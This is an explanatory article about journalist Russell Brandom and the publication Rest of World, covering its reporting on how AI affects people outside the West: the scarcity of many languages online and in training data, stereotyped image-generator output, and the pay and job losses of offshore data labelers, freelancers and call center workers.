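# Russell Brandom and Rest of World's reporting on AI outside the West

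## Brandom's role and what Rest of World set out to do

Russell Brandom is a technology journalist who reported on what U.S. tech companies do outside the West. Until October 2024 he was U.S. tech editor of Rest of World, a nonprofit online publication about technology in Asia, Africa, Latin America and other regions that Western news organizations often skip. He worked there during the first boom in generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request.

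ChatGPT, a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI launched in late 2022, set off the boom. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text. The model produces an answer by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next and adding it. Because it learns from its training text, speakers of a language with little text online start at a disadvantage. Brandom and his colleagues reported on this and on other ways AI affects people outside the United States and Europe. Some do the data work that goes into AI, some lose clients to it, and others want to build their own but depend on chips that the U.S. government may not let them buy.

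Before joining Rest of World, Brandom worked for about ten years at The Verge, a U.S. technology news site, first as a senior reporter and from September 2018 as policy editor. Roush (2022), in *Policy editor Brandom departs The Verge*, reported on December 2, 2022 that he was leaving. Talking Biz News, a business journalism trade site, then announced that Rest of World had hired him to lead coverage of how companies such as Apple, Amazon and Meta operate outside the West. He had probably started by March 8, 2023, when the publication's editor in chief counted a U.S. tech editor among the New York staff. Roush (2024), in *Rest of World tech editor Brandom departs*, reported his exit on October 25, 2024. The technology news site TechCrunch later hired him as its AI editor.

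### The publication and the account it opposed

Sophie Schmidt, the daughter of former Google chief executive and chairman Eric Schmidt, founded Rest of World in 2019, and the site went live in May 2020. She had by then spent a decade living and working in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and had worked for the ride-hailing company Uber and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, according to Stack Overflow (2020), which interviewed her on its podcast. Anup Kaphle, the editor in chief, told the Columbia Journalism Review in its *Q&A* (2023) that Schmidt started the publication because she was frustrated with Silicon Valley's approach to users outside the big Western countries.

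Rest of World's name is a joke about corporate reports, where multinationals use "rest of world" as a heading for all the markets too small or too poor to list separately. Kaphle pointed out that Meta was still doing this in its earnings report for the last quarter of 2022. The publication's profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, *Rest of World*, describes the problem behind the label as "a casual disregard for billions of people".

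Slashdot's *How 'Rest of World' Wants to Change International Tech Coverage* excerpted a 2021 interview that based the case for the publication on two rough figures: almost 5 billion people were online, and about 80% of all humans lived outside the West. A Rest of World photo feature from December 2023 put the number of people outside the West at 4 billion. That is too low for a count of people, since 80% of humanity is more than 6 billion. It works better as a count of internet users, because 80% of 5 billion is 4 billion, though even that is probably a little high, since a larger share of people in rich countries are online. On any of these figures, most internet users live in places that U.S. technology coverage treats as an afterthought.

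Rest of World opposed a habit that, in AI coverage, can be called the Silicon Valley-centred account, which treats U.S. companies, U.S. users and English as the normal case. Few journalists would defend this account if asked. They mostly adopt it by default when they decide which product launch is news, whose complaint is typical, and which language to use when trying out a chatbot.

Two stories from 2023 show some of what the default leaves out. In *How AI shook the world in 2023*, Dib (2023) described at least five chatbots that appeared in India early that year and answered questions in the voice of the Hindu god Krishna. Their makers built them on GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, and had them draw on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. OpenAI probably did not have this use in mind. When Rest of World tried the chatbots, three told users that killing another person was acceptable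 if it was one's duty. Dib also described "Him", an app from the Chinese startup Timedomain that did not depend on any American company. It sent its users, mostly young women, daily voice messages from an artificial boyfriend. When Timedomain announced that it would shut the app down, some users rushed to save the recordings and others approached investors to keep it running.

Rest of World tried to avoid the default by hiring differently. Kaphle, who previously ran the Kathmandu Post in Nepal, told CJR that who gets to tell a story matters, and that local journalists get more of it right. In March 2023 the publication had 22 full-time editorial staff, five of them in the United States. Regional editors in Mexico, Nigeria, Japan, India and Hong Kong assigned stories to staff reporters and to many freelancers. By then it had worked with more than 250 freelance reporters and 200 freelance photographers.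 It published around 500 articles from more than 50 countries that year. Editor and Publisher's *Rest of World names Anup Kaphle editor in chief* noted that labor became one of the publication's main subjects under Kaphle. This helps explain why so much of its AI coverage is about work.

Most of the money came from Schmidt. Wikipedia's *Sophie Schmidt (publisher)*, citing the Wall Street Journal in 2020, says her early investment was $6 million from a family trust and that she planned to spend "as much as" $60 million over ten years. But by 2023 CJR described the commitment as "at least" $60 million. Published accounts do not make clear how much of it she has spent. Outside grants were small by comparison, such as the $200,000 the Ford Foundation gave in 2023 for a reporting fellowship on technology and labor.

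### Exporter

Brandom's post was unusual within this structure because it focused on American companies. In the summer of 2022, Rest of World advertised for an experienced editor with good sources in Silicon Valley to oversee coverage of how U.S. companies operate outside the West. According to the advertisement on Talking Biz News, the editor would also serve as the publication's "ambassador to Silicon Valley", get to know executives, employees and investors, take part in panels and perhaps start a newsletter.

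The newsletter became Exporter. *Rest of World's Brandom to write new tech newsletter* (Ahmed, 2023) announced it on May 12, 2023 as a weekly on the global impact of U.S. technology companies, and the first issue went out on June 1. In the last issue of that year, *Four predictions for 2024* (December 21), Brandom described the plan as covering "what U.S. tech companies do outside their home turf" and said the topic had proved richer than he could have imagined. He wrote that issue in the first person and was willing to take positions, more like a columnist than a news reporter.

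Rest of World existed to move the center of technology coverage away from Silicon Valley, but Exporter still covered Silicon Valley companies, viewing them from other parts of the world. The Krishna chatbots would have suited the newsletter because they ran on an American model, while the Chinese boyfriend app would not have. A newsletter built this way is better at showing how a decision in California affects people in Nairobi or Manila than at showing what those people build for themselves. The job description also created a problem common in industry reporting, since an editor who needs executives to return calls has a reason to go easy on them.

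Both problems had limits. Regional editors covered local companies, so Exporter did not have to. U.S. firms also ran many of the platforms and AI models that people abroad were using in 2023, so leaving those firms out would also have distorted the coverage. Brandom also strayed from the plan at times. Of the four predictions in the December issue, one was about China's chip industry and another was about gig-work reform in countries from Argentina to Pakistan.

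### What can be credited to Brandom

Brandom was an editor who also wrote, so his overall contribution is hard to measure, though his signed work is easy to identify. It includes issues of Exporter, such as one from June 27, 2024 on OpenAI's withdrawal from China, which a Rest of World listing shows under his name. It also includes separate articles, such as one from spring 2024, also listed under his name, on why Google ended a contract with Appen, which supplied workers to test Google's search engine.

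His editing is much harder to trace. An editor overseeing a whole area of coverage, as he did, may commission a story, ask for more reporting and restructure the draft without being credited. None of the notices about his hiring, his newsletter or his departure names an article that he edited, and the publication's listings credit only writers. It also can't be assumed that he edited any given Rest of World story about AI, because regional editors assigned many stories themselves and Michael Zelenko, the executive editor, handled AI too. *Rest of World exec editor hired by The Atlantic* (Roush, 2026) lists AI among the subjects of Zelenko's recent work.

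It makes sense to credit Brandom with the articles he signed, and to credit him as editor only where a source says he edited the piece. Other articles should be credited to their named writers, such as Andrew Deck and Viola Zhou, who wrote several of the best-known AI features of 2023. Their work is good evidence of how Rest of World approached AI, but not of what Brandom thought or did.

### Money, readers and the planned closure

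Rest of World invites suspicion because it criticizes the technology industry with money from the family of a former Google chief. Kaphle told CJR that Schmidt had no say over which stories editors commissioned and had never vetoed one. He said she had chosen a nonprofit so that journalists could pursue stories that a newsroom dependent on clicks and advertisers would turn down. Kaphle was an employee talking about the person who paid for his newsroom, so his word alone carries limited weight. Brandom's article on Google and Appen shows that the publication was willing to examine Google's treatment of a contractor, but one article cannot show whether writers avoided other subjects without being told to.

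The family's interest in AI has since become more direct. Heer (2026), in *Rest of World Faces Prospect of Shutting Down*, pointed to a report that Eric Schmidt owns 1% of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Heer called Rest of World essential reading and did not accuse it of bias. He complained that the gain from that holding alone could probably pay for the publication for years, but apparently would not.

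By then the publication was in serious trouble. Tani (2026), in *Rest of World faces prospect of shutting down*, reported for the news site Semafor that the search and social media traffic Rest of World depended on had disappeared. Roush (2026), in *What's caused Rest of World's downfall*, quotes Tani as dating the drop to around the start of the second Trump administration. Rest of World responded by prioritizing Western readers, choosing regions such as China that it expected to appeal to Americans, and requiring visitors to register before reading, but it continued to lose readers.

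Rest of World described its new direction in a March 2026 advertisement for an editor in chief, reprinted in Roush (2026), *Rest of World seeks an editor in chief*. The advertisement announced a "strategic pivot" toward how the world was reorganizing itself in response to U.S. actions. Candidates needed an instinct for what "our Western audience" cares about and had to be based in the United States or Britain. The newsroom had eleven journalists, half as many as three years earlier. This direction is hard to reconcile with a mission of treating people outside the West as more than a footnote to American events, although the same advertisement promised to reach readers tired of a U.S.-centric echo chamber. Brandom had left well before the pivot, but it applies to the whole publication an approach that resembles the Exporter newsletter's, with the United States as the subject and other countries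 as the places where its actions are felt.

Rest of World's leaders told Semafor that it had lost readers because the technology world had moved to the right, and one senior leader thought that readers who once wanted global journalism now preferred podcasts, YouTube shows and chatbots. Werdmuller (2026), who quoted these remarks in *Rest of World tells vital stories about the impact of tech*, found this plausible and added the general decline in links from search engines and social media as another cause. But he had also heard that subscriptions were growing at Wired, which is at least as critical of the industry. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology readers simply lost their taste for criticism. He wondered whether Schmidt's money was part of the problem, since such long-lasting funding may have made it harder to test other ways of surviving until late.

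On October 25, 2026, Schmidt wrote to donors that Rest of World would stop publishing as a standalone organization at the end of January 2027. In the letter, which Talking Biz News printed in *Rest of World to cease publication as standalone in 2027* (2026), she recalled the original aim of looking beyond "the usual Silicon Valley lens" and said that Rest of World had covered more than 100 countries and employed more than 400 local freelancers. She was negotiating to hand the name and archive to a larger institution, and promised that the site would stay online. The next day, Editor and Publisher's *Rest of World faces standalone shutdown as search for a new home* (2026) stressed that a merger was still possible. By early December 2026, no new owner had come forward publicly.

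## How the web's language imbalance reaches AI

In early June 2023, a few days after the first issue of Exporter, Rest of World published a short data article by Brandom on the languages that dominate the internet. His byline appears in Nieman Lab (2023), a Harvard site about journalism, whose reading list dates the article June 8, but Werdmuller had already linked to it on June 7 in *The most used languages on the internet* (2023).

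Brandom's article used a count of websites to argue that the web underrepresents many languages. Its last paragraph extended the point to AI, suggesting that a language model trained on the internet has not learned from everyone. That extension was an inference, and other researchers dispute the count.

### Counting websites and speakers

Rest of World combined data from two sources. W3Techs, an Austrian firm that mainly tracks the programming languages and software behind websites, scans public sites and sorts them by human language. Ethnologue, a nonprofit, estimates how many people speak each language. Comparing the two shows roughly which languages have a larger or smaller share of the web than their number of speakers would suggest.

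English had by far the most sites. It accounted for just over 55% of them but was the first language of 4.7% of people, according to Sherwood News' *Web of language*, which reused the survey. Its share of sites was therefore about 12 times its share of native speakers. Chinese had 1.4% of sites and 16.4% of people, or about a twelfth of its proportional share. Hindi had 0.07% of sites, while its roughly 350 million native speakers make up 4.3% of the world's population, according to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024). That is about a sixtieth of its proportional share.

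Counting only native speakers makes English look as dominant as possible, because it leaves out the many people who learn it later. Internet Society's *What are the most used languages on the Internet?* estimates that about 16% of people speak English, natively or not, which lowers the ratio to about 3.4. The lower ratio is better for judging how many people can read what is online. Brandom was more interested in how many can use the web in the language they grew up with, and the higher ratio is fair for that purpose.

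The article also claimed that the gap between spoken and online language had widened as the web grew. W3Techs' own records don't support this. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 55.6% of sites in January 2015 and 57.7% in January 2023, with a dip and a peak in between. *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 49.5% by August 2026. The records are also erratic, with German falling from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and returning to 5.9% by 2026. This probably reflects a change in W3Techs' sample or method rather than a real drop in the share of German sites.

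### The dispute over the count

Brandom told readers to treat the data as a broad survey, not a precise measurement. The scans miss anything behind a login, including most apps and social networks, and probably undercount Chinese as a result. They also don't cover every page of large sites such as Reddit, so they can miss non-English communities on mostly English sites.

The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI), a civil society group that has measured languages online since 1998, thinks the problem is much worse. Its main complaint in *English@Web* is that W3Techs appears to count each site under a single language and to choose English whenever the site offers it.

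OBDILCI's *W3Techs Multilingualism Bias* demonstrates the effect on an imaginary web of five sites. Three have one language each (English, French and Spanish), the fourth has English and French, and the fifth has all three. If every site with an English version counts as English, English has three of the five sites, or 60%. But only three of the sites' eight language versions are in English, or 37.5%. Counting individual pages gives 40%. OBDILCI checked 1,000 popular sites by hand and found an average of about two language versions per site, so it argues that W3Techs' figure of about 50% for English should be about 25%.

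W3Techs confirms that it counts sites, not pages, and treats subdomains as part of the same site, so all the language editions of Wikipedia would count as one. But the observatory says W3Techs scans only the million most visited sites, while W3Techs says it scans "many millions" and uses popularity lists only for its rankings.

The observatory publishes two sets of figures of its own, which OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* updated in April 2026. They give very different answers for some languages:

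| Language | W3Techs, share of sites, 2026 | OBDILCI, million most visited sites | OBDILCI, whole web |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| Chinese | 1.3% | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Hindi | below 0.1% | 0.75% | 3.8% |
| Bengali | 0.1% | 0.33% | 1.5% |

The whole-web figures that seem to refute Brandom's article come from a model, not a count. OBDILCI's *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* explains that the model assumes a language has more pages when more of its speakers are online, then adjusts for factors such as internet traffic and the languages that apps support. The model is therefore a poor test of whether some languages have far less text than their number of speakers would suggest, because it largely assumes that they don't. OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT* gives a margin of error of ±20% and says the model may overestimate Indian languages. The best independent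 support for the model is a count by Netsweeper, a web-filtering company, which says it classified 12 billion pages and found 26.3% in English and 19.8% in Chinese. But Netsweeper has not explained how it chose the pages.

Even the critics' figures for the most visited sites show a shortage. Hindi makes up 0.75% of the content on those sites but is spoken by 5.7% of the world's people, including as a second language, so it has about an eighth of its proportional share. Brandom's survey probably overstated English by a factor of about two, and its Chinese figure is close to worthless, but it was right that Hindi and Bengali are scarce on the part of the web that most people visit.

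Nieman Lab repeated the headline number with the warning about its precision, but Sherwood News left the warning out. In April 2024, The Atlantic wrote in *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages* that more than half of all websites are in English, though it may have taken that figure directly from W3Techs. The AI research paper *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* also used W3Techs data to decide which languages count as having little text online, and put Hindi at 0.04%.

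### From websites to training text

When a language has fewer websites, there is less public text for training chatbots, which can make them write and reason worse in that language. Brandom noted that companies often used public web text to train models such as Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4, and wrote that this "suggests" they were building the same imbalance into AI. His article measured only the websites and did not examine a training set or test a chatbot.

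A language's share of websites differs from its share of training text because sites vary widely in length, and because developers delete duplicates and junk, add books and computer code, and can include more of a language on purpose. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of roughly 300 billion web pages. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) puts English at 46.45% of the archive, Japanese at 5.09% and Chinese at 4.17%. English's share is somewhat smaller than in Brandom's survey, while Chinese's is three times as large.

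Many languages are as scarce in the archive as in the survey. An Economist article, *Polyglot machines*, described the share of Telugu, a major language of southern India, as "not even a rounding error". *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) found that Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, barely appears in the main sources of training text, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, is overrepresented. How much text a language has probably depends more on money, schooling and a state that publishes in it than on its number of speakers.

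The text that does exist in smaller languages is often bad. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), web pages in these languages are more likely to be pornography, nonsense or not language at all. Much of the clean text comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary records, so a model's training data may include plenty of scripture in a language and hardly any ordinary conversation. Machine translation makes this worse. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes how well-meaning people publish machine-translated pages in languages they can't check, and developers then collect those pages as training data.

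Aindriya Barua, who built a tool for detecting hate speech in Indian languages, thinks the shortage of text is smaller than it looks and blames a lack of political will more than a lack of data. Barua told BehanBox's *The Biases And Blinkers Of Big Tech's Language Models* that people in India now write constantly in their own languages, but in messages and social media posts. They often mix in English and type Hindi in Latin letters with no fixed spelling, so one common word can be "hai", "he" or "h". Brandom's caveat about logins therefore matters for AI too, because a scan of public websites misses this text and the platforms that hold it are mostly American.

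### Tests by Brandom's colleagues

Two Rest of World projects later in 2023 looked at what AI systems actually produced. No source connects Brandom with either.

The first, in September, tested ChatGPT in languages including Bengali, Kurdish, Tamil, Swahili, Urdu and Tigrinya. According to Best of AI's summary, *We tested ChatGPT in Bengali, Kurdish, and Tamil. It failed* (2023), the chatbot mistranslated, made up words and gave illogical answers. It could not write a legible poem in Tamil, which has a long literary tradition. The newer GPT-4 did better but still struggled with complex tasks in Bengali. Researchers told Rest of World that OpenAI should pay to fix this because the company was profiting from ChatGPT and marketing it as a translator.

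A journalist's test like this can show that failures happen, but not how often. The article also cited *ChatGPT Beyond English*, a more systematic study by Lai, Ngo and colleagues that covered 37 languages and seven types of task and also found weaker results outside English. Both describe the models of 2023. Even so, BehanBox opened its 2026 interviews with a finding of "complete nonsense" from an investigation of ChatGPT, apparently the journalist's, as if it described current chatbots.

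The second project, in October, was about images. Longreads' *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes* (2023) credits the story to Victoria Turk, and the story won an Online Journalism Award. Rest of World asked the image generator Midjourney for a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food from each of six countries: China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States. Midjourney made 100 images for each combination, 3,000 in all.

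The images for each prompt were very similar. Of the 100 images of "an Indian person", 99 seemed to show a man, nearly always an old one, and 92 showed a turban or something like it. A sombrero or similar hat appeared in 99 of the images of "a Mexican person". Most of the Nigerian houses pictured were run-down. For four of the countries, the typical "woman" had skin at least two levels lighter on a six-level scale than the typical "person". Images of Chinese food often showed three chopsticks, although an odd number is a bad omen in China.

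Midjourney stereotyped Americans as well as people from poorer countries, putting a flag in all 100 images of "an American person". Showing Mexicans only in sombreros is probably more harmful, however, because fewer other images of Mexicans circulate abroad to correct the impression.

Language is one plausible cause. Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, and in LAION-5B, a large public collection of such pairs, 2.3 billion have English captions, as many as in more than 100 other languages combined. People in Delhi rarely caption a photo of a friend "an Indian person", but a stock photo agency selling to foreigners might. Still, Midjourney would not say what it trained on, and Rest of World wrote all its prompts in English, so the study can't show how much language contributed. The study also tested only Midjourney. In response, AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators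 produce more problematic stereotypes than others* reported that other generators were making serious efforts to vary their output but had not found a reliable fix.

A later study found a similar pattern in text. Researchers at the University of Oxford asked ChatGPT to compare places in 20.3 million queries. When they asked where people are smarter, it ranked almost all low-income countries at the bottom, especially those in Africa. The same associations could affect answers to more ordinary questions.

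### How large the gap is now

The failures of 2023 are a poor guide to current models. In 2025, researchers asked 36 language models the same 11,829 questions in many languages. The models did well in languages with plenty of text, but scored up to 24.3% lower in those with little. In another 2025 test, on the language and culture of Bangladesh, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 73%, roughly 7% below their results on a standard English exam. GPT-4o answered only 38% of the questions about Bengali pronunciation correctly.

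These results fit the last step of Brandom's inference, that less text leads to weaker output, but the loss is far smaller than the shortage of text. Bengali accounts for about 0.1% of websites by W3Techs' count, yet the two models answered nearly three quarters of the questions. A model can apply much of what it learned in English, such as history, to other languages, but it needs Bengali text or speech to learn how Bengali sounds, and GPT-4o did badly on that. Both models date from 2024, so current ones probably do better.

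Smaller languages are much worse off. In *Linguistic diversity on the Internet*, Pimienta (2026) estimates that fewer than twenty of nearly 7,500 languages have fully functional large models. Pimienta works for OBDILCI, which argues that the web is far more multilingual than W3Techs suggests, so he has little reason to exaggerate the shortage. The share of people left out is much smaller than the share of languages, because the largest languages have so many speakers.

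### Models built for particular regions

Some developers are building models for more languages themselves instead of waiting for American companies to do it. *Babel* (2025) presents an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, for 25 languages. Its developers chose the languages by number of speakers rather than by how much text was available, and say they cover more than 90% of the world's people. India is spending about 12 billion rupees on models for its 22 official languages under its BharatGen program, according to BehanBox. The Indian government has also tried a cheaper approach with a chatbot that tells farmers about state benefits. The chatbot combines a translation model with a language model, so the language model doesn't have to work in the farmer's language.

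Latin America has a different problem, because Spanish has plenty of text online. It ranks second in W3Techs' count and third in the observatory's. Yet Rest of World reported, in a headline listed on Bored Reading, that the region was "fed up with ChatGPT" and building its own model, with dozens of organizations taking part. The partners wanted a model that better understood Latin American culture and ways of speaking, which the number of Spanish websites doesn't measure.

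Builders of regional models face the same shortage of text as everyone else. In Malaysia, a developer named Nooh told Fortune (2025) that synthetic text was the way to capture the country's 16 dialects. One way to make synthetic text is to machine-translate English material. This produces a lot of text quickly, but the text still covers what English speakers chose to write about, and the model learns any translation errors.

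A national model can also put small languages at a disadvantage, as English did to larger ones. Leki Choden, who works in technology in Bhutan, told BehanBox that a language with a different accent and vocabulary in each valley could end up with a single official digital version. Younger speakers might then change how they talk to suit the machine. The chatbot Choden's company built for its shopping site still has trouble with local words such as "bangchung", a small woven bamboo basket.

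## The workers who train AI and compete with it

AI developers need workers as well as text, and they find many of those workers outside the West. Some do data labeling, which means tagging, ranking or correcting the material an AI system learns from. Others do content moderation, finding and removing material that a platform or AI company forbids. Other workers sell services such as writing, illustration and customer support to clients in rich countries, and now compete with AI for that work.

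The Silicon Valley-centred account of AI leaves out these workers. In that account, AI needs little human labor and affects the jobs of office staff in the United States first. Rest of World's labor reporting contradicted both claims. The first is easy to disprove, but it is harder to settle whether offshore workers felt AI's effects before Americans did.

### From client to worker

A carmaker training software to recognize pedestrians needs footage in which someone has already marked them. It can hire Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies training data. Scale posts the work as separate tasks on Remotasks, a platform it owns, for workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. They mark every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, frame by frame and from every camera angle. One labeler spent eight hours on a several-second clip and earned about $10, or $1.25 an hour.

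Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, earns 5 to 25 cents each for smaller tasks on Appen, a data company. The tasks include choosing a movie's genre, solving a math problem and deciding whether AI made an image, Rest of World reported in April 2025. AIwire (2024) put Appen's lowest rate at 2 cents.

Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) describes developers that subcontract labeling to companies that subcontract it again, which makes it harder for workers to form a union. Contracts often forbid the intermediaries from discussing their clients. In *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, Wangari and Vaidyanathan described a new map of people in 39 African countries who worked for outsourcing firms based in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some of those firms did not fully comply with legal requests for data about their workers.

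ChatGPT depended on this kind of labor too. OpenAI wanted a detector that would stop toxic text from reaching users, so in November 2021 it began sending tens of thousands of snippets to Sama, an outsourcing firm with a large office in Nairobi. Some described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in detail. The Kenyans who labeled them earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, which interviewed the reporter who broke the story. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies data work, told Rest of World that large models wouldn't exist without such workers. That is a little too strong, because a language model learns most of what it knows from unlabeled text, but labeling does a lot to make the model usable.

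### Brandom's articles on data work

In 2024, Brandom had bylines on two articles about what happens to these workers when the work is withdrawn. No source credits him with editing the other labor stories discussed here.

The first was about people who rated Google's search results for Appen. Google gave notice in January 2024 that it would end the contract on March 19. Appen had earned $82.8 million from Google in 2023 at a gross margin of 26%, according to Search Engine Roundtable, so about $61 million went to direct costs, presumably mostly pay. The raters had recently won a raise with help from a union of Google employees, though it was smaller than they wanted, and Appen had then laid off many of them. Brandom (2024), in *Google Cuts off an $83 Million Ghost Labor Contract*, presented the decision as cost cutting, with outsourced workers the first to go. The Digital Speaker's *As AI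 Improves, the Invisible Workforce Looses Its Job*, a summary of the article, adds that Google hinted at replacing the raters with AI and automation, which is only weak evidence that AI caused the cut.

The other article reported that Remotasks had shut out workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan that March. Jon Gold summarized it in Computerworld's *Scale cuts off subsidiary's remote workers in several countries* (2024). People who tried to log in saw a message that the service was unavailable in their location, and Scale did not comment. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) supports Brandom's account. Okinyi, who had worked for Remotasks in Nairobi, interviewed others who lost their accounts and estimated that thousands of accounts in African countries were closed.

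### Offshore workers in 2023

Andrew Deck's *The Workers at the Frontlines of the AI Revolution*, published by Rest of World on July 11, 2023, is about offshore outsourced workers who compete with AI. These workers are hired by contract or commission in one country to do work for clients in another. The interviewees included call center operators in Manila, programmers in Lahore and designers in Cairo.

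Programmers did well. Rehand Haider in Lahore estimated that demand for his help adding AI to businesses had grown by two thirds in six months. Ali Zeeshan, a data scientist in Islamabad, got three times as many commissions after he started offering AI services.

Santiago Bautista González, an illustrator in Guadalajara, Mexico, made about $1,500 in a good month on the freelance site Fiverr, but his income fell by a third in January 2023. He started selling images made with Midjourney at his usual price, and the attention also brought him more orders for hand-drawn work. Rafael Rodríguez Deustúa, another illustrator in the city, refused to use AI and found himself competing against AI images in design contests.

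Some of the gains hurt other workers. Wu Dayu, who runs a design studio in Shenzhen, used to spend about $3,500 and at least a week on a catalog showing six sets of clothes. With AI he needed two people, one day and $140, and in April he laid off 60% of his staff. On Fiverr, 120 AI-written articles cost $90, or 75 cents each, which is too little for a copywriter working without AI to live on, even in a poor country.

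Deck also reported on a survey of more than 31,000 employees in technology, finance and media, many of them at large Silicon Valley companies. These are the office workers at the center of most U.S. coverage. About 63% expected their employer to hire fewer outside contractors because of generative AI, but only 24% were concerned that it would make their own jobs redundant. The survey measured employees' expectations rather than their companies' actions, and people often think their own jobs are safer than other people's.

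Interviews like Deck's are good at showing how a job changes, but they can't show whether more people gained or lost. Freelancers who still get work on a platform are also easier for a reporter to find than those who have given up, so the article may make adapting look easier than it was. Rest of World paid four freelancers to do a job twice, once with AI and once without, which illustrated their methods but did not measure quality or time saved. One of them, a virtual assistant in the Philippines, said ChatGPT improved her writing but saved her no time.

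### Ghostwriters and data workers who lost income

Rest of World had already found clearer losses in Kenya, among people who write assignments for American college students. In April 2023, it reported that Collins, a 27-year-old writer, was making $500 to $800 a month, down from $900 to $1,200 in 2022. Wade Brian, a student who had been doing up to 60 assignments a month, got barely 10 in March. These were the writers' own figures, and AI was probably not the only cause of the losses, since another writer pointed out that many newcomers had joined the trade. Collins had also begun using ChatGPT for material he used to buy from other freelancers, so he was passing some of his loss on to them.

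John Kamau, who had done this work since 2014, disagreed with Collins. He thought students would still need someone to edit AI text to escape detection. For a while he seemed to have a point. Later in 2023, a writer told Context, in *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?*, that demand had risen again as lecturers learned to spot AI text.

At the peak early this decade, researchers estimated that at least 40,000 people in Nairobi were doing other people's homework for money, and the trade has since shrunk to almost nothing, according to The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*, which summarizes New York Times reporting. The trade was built on cheating, but it gave graduates an income. In 2022, the Kenyan government had adopted a ten-year plan to move graduates into online outsourcing. Legitimate freelancers lost work too. People Daily, a Kenyan newspaper,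 cites a Harvard Business School report that found demand had fallen by 30% for freelance writing and 17% for graphic design and 3D modelling since chatbots arrived.

In Venezuela, the people losing work had helped train AI. Educated Venezuelans joined labeling platforms around 2018, when their currency had become nearly worthless and the platforms paid in dollars. They made up to 75% of the workforce at some companies. According to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, Fuentes had signed up for Appen while studying for a career in the oil industry, and the side job became her main one when the economy collapsed.

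By 2025, one Venezuelan AI worker was waiting days, weeks or months for a task. "Every year, there have been fewer tasks," she said in a passage that *Venezuelan AI workers* (2025) reprints. She and 19 other Venezuelans ran a WhatsApp group to take turns watching for new tasks, including at night.

Generative AI is a plausible cause of the disappearing tasks because it can now produce some of the training data that people used to make. The Institute for New Economic Thinking says companies are cutting back on simple tasks and moving to more specialized evaluation. It also describes companies that leave a country to avoid complaints and demands for better conditions. A Venezuelan whose tasks disappear can't easily tell whether they went to a machine or to a worker in another country.

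### Call centers since 2023

Call centers are a better test of whether AI displaces offshore workers because they employ so many. In 2023 Teleperformance, one of the largest call center companies, estimated that AI could handle 20% to 30% of its calls by 2026. Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI Global Union, told Deck that the estimate was public relations by a company whose share price had fallen.

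Philippine call centers kept hiring through 2025, according to industry association data cited by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Fortune reports that the data had call center employment rising every year from 2016 and nearly doubling, to 2 million. The association has an interest in announcing growth, and the 2 million figure probably covers the whole outsourcing industry, which Deck put at 1.6 million workers in 2023. Even so, the industry seems to have grown through the first three years after ChatGPT's launch.

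Slok argued that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, the job losses would show up first in India and the Philippines. He also pointed out that the Philippine unemployment rate fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026. This evidence is less persuasive, because the comparison starts during the pandemic and because someone who leaves a call center for a worse job still counts as employed. Neither figure covers American call centers, so they can't show whether AI affected American workers sooner.

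AI may help companies move work offshore. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when language is less of a barrier. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%.

Jobs can change even for workers who keep them. Renzo Bahala, a trainee agent in the Philippines, told Rest of World in late 2024 that he was taking more calls and that an AI program monitored every one. He could get a demerit for stumbling over his script.

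Content moderators may have more to fear from automation. In 2022, an expert told TBIJ, a British investigative newsroom, that using AI to moderate video was too expensive. Two years later, TikTok told TBIJ that automated systems removed 80% of the content that broke its rules (TBIJ, 2025).

### Pay, alternatives and organizing

Defenders of data work argue that it pays better than the other work available to the people who do it. Sama recruited from Nairobi's informal settlements and paid moderators $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, according to a Coda Story article excerpted by Longreads. Grace Mutung'u, a digital rights researcher in Nairobi, said in the article that the job seemed a big step up for young people whose families had worked in factories, because it paid more and was less physically demanding. The distress over Remotasks' closure supports this view, since people with equally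 good alternatives would have had less to lose.

But the pay is not always better. Workers in the Philippines said they often earned far less than the local minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Rosano's *Behind the AI boom, the armies of overseas workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* describes Charisse, 23, who spent four hours on a $2 task and received 30 cents. Scale said it was proud to pay a living wage and that late payments were "exceedingly rare". The Washington Post's *Scale AI’s Remotasks workers in the Philippines cry foul over low pay* found frequent notices of late or missing payments on Remotasks' internal messaging system.

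Comparing wages also leaves out the harm that moderation can do. In *I was a content moderator for Facebook*, a former Sama employee describes workers as traumatized and says 185 former moderators are suing Sama and Meta in Kenya. Sama says it stopped doing content moderation by March 2023.

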